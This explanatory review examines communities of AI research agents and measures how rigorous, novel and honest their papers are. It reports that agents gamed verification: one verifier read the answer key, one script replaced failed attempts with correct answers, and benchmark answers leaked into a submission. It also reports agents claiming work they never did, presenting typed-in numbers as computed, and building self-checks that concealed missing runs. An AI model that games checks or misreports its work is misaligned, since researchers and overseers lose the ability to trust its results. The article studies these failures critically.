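When a credit outage stopped the journal's referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a prompt gave a model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

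Another agent checked its own submission after the editor's warning, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

Three submissions are a small sample, but a referee could hardly find faults like these without the code. Torres notes that MoltJournal, which Törnberg built, has no editor-in-chief and relies on software to enforce its rules. A journal like that would need an explicit rule to make anyone open the code.

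A guest editor then tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning them into scripts and running the scripts on the data that the agents had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms classed as major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 classed as minor.

Major criticisms were about two and a half times as likely to be fatal as minor ones, so the referees were not objecting at random. But about half of the major criticisms were not fatal and 24 of the minor ones were, so an author could not have relied on that label alone to decide whether to give up a conclusion. Several criticisms may concern the same paper, so these figures don't show what share of the papers were wrong.

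The organisers also tested 21 AI judges that read only text, and all of them failed a simple check involving text with scrambled words. Many of the agents also shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models. Torres reports a similar problem in a protein-design competition, where one team found that a separate reviewing agent helped but missed some errors because the agents shared assumptions.

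### Mistakes about what results mean

The agents were worse at interpreting results than at reporting them. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65%, and an agent compares the two versions on 200 questions each. The difference will fail to reach significance about four times in five. If the agent then reports that the method has no effect, it is wrong even though its numbers are accurate.

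Rewarding negative results can make this mistake more harmful, because more negative results then get published and cited. A referee could catch many such errors by asking how large an effect the study could have detected. The journal's referees flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of submissions, but they also objected to most corrected drafts, so the true rate may be lower.

In another case, agents hit thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a service too many requests, and plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning the plotting code would have produced the same graph, so finding the mistake would have required checking what caused the failures.

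### Rigour and novelty

Two Gemini models, given no authorship information, compared 202 of the studies with human preprints from the same months. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching their claims to the evidence. They scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

In the study, all of the agents' overall advantage in rigour over humans came from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The replication system may explain the first laboratory's advantage, but that laboratory also had the most time. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) summarised the study as finding that agents did more rigorous research than humans, which is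 too generous to most of the agents.

The ratings are also weak evidence because models produced them from the text alone. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) surveyed 6,749 scientists, who rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. The Gemini models gave the agents high marks for careful claims, although many of the agents had misread their null results. Those marks could still be fair if the human preprints were worse, but models reading only the text might have mistaken cautious wording for careful reasoning.

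The organisers found a much larger gap in novelty within one subject, continual learning, which means training a model on new material without making it forget what it already knows. They compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted at leading conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. 76% of the human papers offered a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies.

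This comparison favours the humans, because conferences had already rejected many weaker human papers. If a conference had accepted only the best 31 of the 125 agent studies, including every study with something new and every successful fix, about 80% of those accepted would have introduced something new. Only about 45% would have had a fix that beat the strongest method. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap in novelty, but probably not the gap in successful fixes. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves, and proposed no solution.

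The agents also built little on one another's work. Chains of citations, in which one study cites a second that cites a third, were no deeper than in a random baseline.

### Research City

The growth claim comes from Research City, the community that Asaria and colleagues run. Their count of ten thousand researchers includes every agent that has ever worked there. One person, called the mayor, controls the total budget and decides what to ask for. Each round of funding works as follows:

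1. The mayor publishes a call that states a broad aim, a budget and a time limit, and sends it to some or all of the labs.
2. Each principal investigator in those labs either proposes a project, with a method and a budget, or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal independently, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants until the budget for the call runs out.
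5. Each successful principal investigator directs a group of about a hundred agents, and the group returns a report that gives the source of every number.
6. In later rounds, skeptics can apply for money to test the results, without any contact with the agents they check.

By October 2026 the labs had filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens of them had become projects. On a 100-point scale, the judges of method and value gave average scores within a point of each other, while the judge of boldness averaged about 12 points lower. The proposals may not have been bold, or that judge may have been too harsh. Asaria and colleagues could find out which by changing the judge's instructions and rescoring the same proposals.

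The first call named no technique, so the labs came up with growth on their own. The early paper that found a small gain left open both the accounting and whether the gain came from the small model's weights or from the training schedule that growth requires.

The rebuild was a response to a later call sent to every lab. The grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, than a model trained from scratch on the same budget. The lab worked out the 30% saving by comparing this result with the trend across its from-scratch runs.

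These two figures imply that ordinary training would need about 43% more computing to lower perplexity by 17%. At that rate, doubling the computing would lower perplexity by about 30%. Large language models improve much more slowly, so the experiments were probably small, and the saving could be quite different at a larger scale.

The rebuild answered the accounting question for one set of rules but didn't show where the gain comes from. The paper identifies an experiment that would. The labs that tested the claim still disagree, and the mayor's new call may not resolve their disagreement if the labs first need to agree on what to count.

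Labs in the city have also reported failures that an agent eager to please might have hidden. One lab found that widening a model late in training made it unusable, and another reported that neither of its remedies for a demographic bias worked. Asaria and colleagues asked one group to prove tighter bounds on R(5,5), an unknown number in a famous counting problem. The proof had to be simple enough to check by hand. The group found no such proof and reported where each method had failed.

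It is hard to tell how much the institutions contributed to any of this. Asaria and colleagues don't name the models the agents ran on. AI judges assessed the proposals, and no one outside the project had reviewed the finished papers. The mayor also wrote each later call after seeing the labs' papers, so a person helped steer the research towards the questions that mattered. Asaria and colleagues had not yet compared the city with an unorganised group of agents, or a group under a single planner, on the same computing budget.

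### Station

Station is a much smaller community, and its builders did compare it with other systems. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran it with three Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents and one GPT-5.5 agent. The agents choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A new agent works alone for its first 20 rounds so that it can form its own ideas before seeing the others'.

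Du and Chung worried that agents would drift towards easy questions without a score to measure their progress, so they added a Supervisor, an agent that does no research and makes the others stay with a chosen direction for a fixed period. Every 50 rounds, each agent also has to stop and assess whether its work is important and worth continuing.

For the main test, Du and Chung gave the agents the research questions of three papers presented at ICLR but hid the findings. They also provided the models or other materials needed for the experiments, cut off internet access and did not intervene during the runs. They had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, and a GPT-5.5 agent counted how many parts appeared in the final reports with supporting evidence. An expert who graded reports blind largely agreed with its grading.

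Two other systems, both centrally controlled, received the same questions. In Codex Multiagent-v2, one agent delegates work to others, while AI Scientist-v2 searches through a tree of possible experiments. The table gives the share of findings each recovered. AI Scientist-v2 has a range because it ran on three different models in turn.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
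|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing model makes plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
| Whether language models' outputs have a simple structure | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| How recurrent neural networks remember past inputs | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% to 11.1% |

Some of the models may have been trained on the original papers. But the other systems ran on the same models and recovered far less, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead. Du and Chung gave all the systems the same amount of time for experiments, but the systems may have generated different amounts of text.

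Station did worst on the question about recurrent networks, where agents had to train the networks themselves. They often tried to improve the networks' memory, which had a clear score, instead of explaining how it worked. One author of the paper on planning rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. The author gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and thought the proposals focused on minor details. Scientists in the survey by Evans preferred ideas that resembled their own, so another expert might have given higher ratings.

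Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without a paper to rediscover. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences written by another model picks up that model's preferences, such as a liking for cats. The agents found that the effect was strongest when the part of the model being trained was neither very small nor very large. Human researchers reported the same result at about that time. The agents also found that when the preferences failed to transfer, training only the early layers restored the effect, a finding Du and Chung believe is new.

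This finding may depend on the training settings. Du and Chung cite a post by Lawrence Feng whose title says that subliminal learning happens at every model size, given enough data and the right learning rate. People also searched the agents' output for promising findings and checked them, so these successes don't show whether the agents could have identified the findings themselves.

The same environment has produced new theorems in mathematics, where a proof can settle whether a result is right. Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, lists an August 2026 paper in which agents from different model families found new results in geometry, again without a central coordinator. One result concerned how many equal spheres can touch another sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions.

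### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, was an earlier and looser experiment in which AI models were both first authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it received 253 complete papers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each one from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

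The organisers gave all three models the same instructions, tuned on human reviews, yet GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini's 4.23. On the papers that experts also read, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only favourable results. Averaging the scores gave the most generous model a lot of influence, since a paper could reach the human stage with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others.

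People still did much of the research. The human co-authors estimated that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. The conference therefore accepted about 12% of the papers produced almost entirely by AI and 21% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

An automated search found no match for at least one reference in 56% of the submissions. Human review did not remove every error. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found accepted papers with results that contradicted the code, and many of those papers apparently came from this conference. Published papers also leave out failed projects. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four projects by six agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper at the conference.

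### Papers by agents working alone

The Carnegie Mellon study by Lee and colleagues gives some idea of what agents produce without a community. In that study, 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check. Scientists set the questions, but each agent did the research alone. There was no time limit, and the researchers restarted any agent that stopped with an incomplete submission, up to five times. An agent's longer runs did not produce better papers than its shorter ones.

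In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't. In only two, the agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that agents accepted weak checks of their own work in 58. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from the same program, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. A reviewer with the original plan could have found the gap easily, but rerunning the agent's check would have repeated the mistake.

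*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these errors.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. People agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a community that rejected every uncertified number would discard a lot of sound work. An AI verifier with the same evidence confirmed more of the true claims but accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers.

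The failure rate depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model grade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many of them as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had. Even if that ratio held for all 135 papers, about 93 would still fail.

### Separating the rules from the models

These trials can show what a protocol contributes only where the rules changed and the models stayed the same, as in one comparison from Station. When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and the regular self-assessments, the agents recovered 57.9% of the findings on the planning question, down from 75.8%, or about six findings in 11 instead of about eight. The agents were less likely to build on their early discoveries.

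Each version was run only three times, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because GPT-5.5 wrote every self-assessment, even for agents that ran on Gemini or Claude. Without either mechanism, Station still recovered three times as much as the best of the other systems. Most of its lead on that question must therefore come from something else, such as the mixture of models or the papers that the agents shared.

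The 936-agent study also tested a rule directly. Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. This supports Research City's practice of withholding results between conferences. The journal's success when its editor read the code is weaker evidence about rules, because nobody assigned papers at random to the two kinds of review. The evidence from the first laboratory's replication system is weaker for the same reason.

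The Carnegie Mellon results mainly reflect differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 failed the integrity check on all 45 of their papers. With the same software and instructions, Opus 5.5 passed on 4 of 15. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 and GPT-6 Astra on 11. Switching to a newer model therefore removed many errors without any change in the protocol. The invented references at Agents4Science may likewise reflect the models of 2025 more than how the conference worked.

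The low novelty of the 936 agents' work is harder to explain. Evans found that reasoning models explore a wider range of ideas than other language models, which suggests that the choice of model matters. The agents' working conditions may also have limited novelty, because the rules rewarded valid checks and negative results, and most experiments had to be small enough for others to rerun. Rerunning the same laboratories with newer models, and separately with the same models but more credit for new methods, would help show which of these factors held the agents back.
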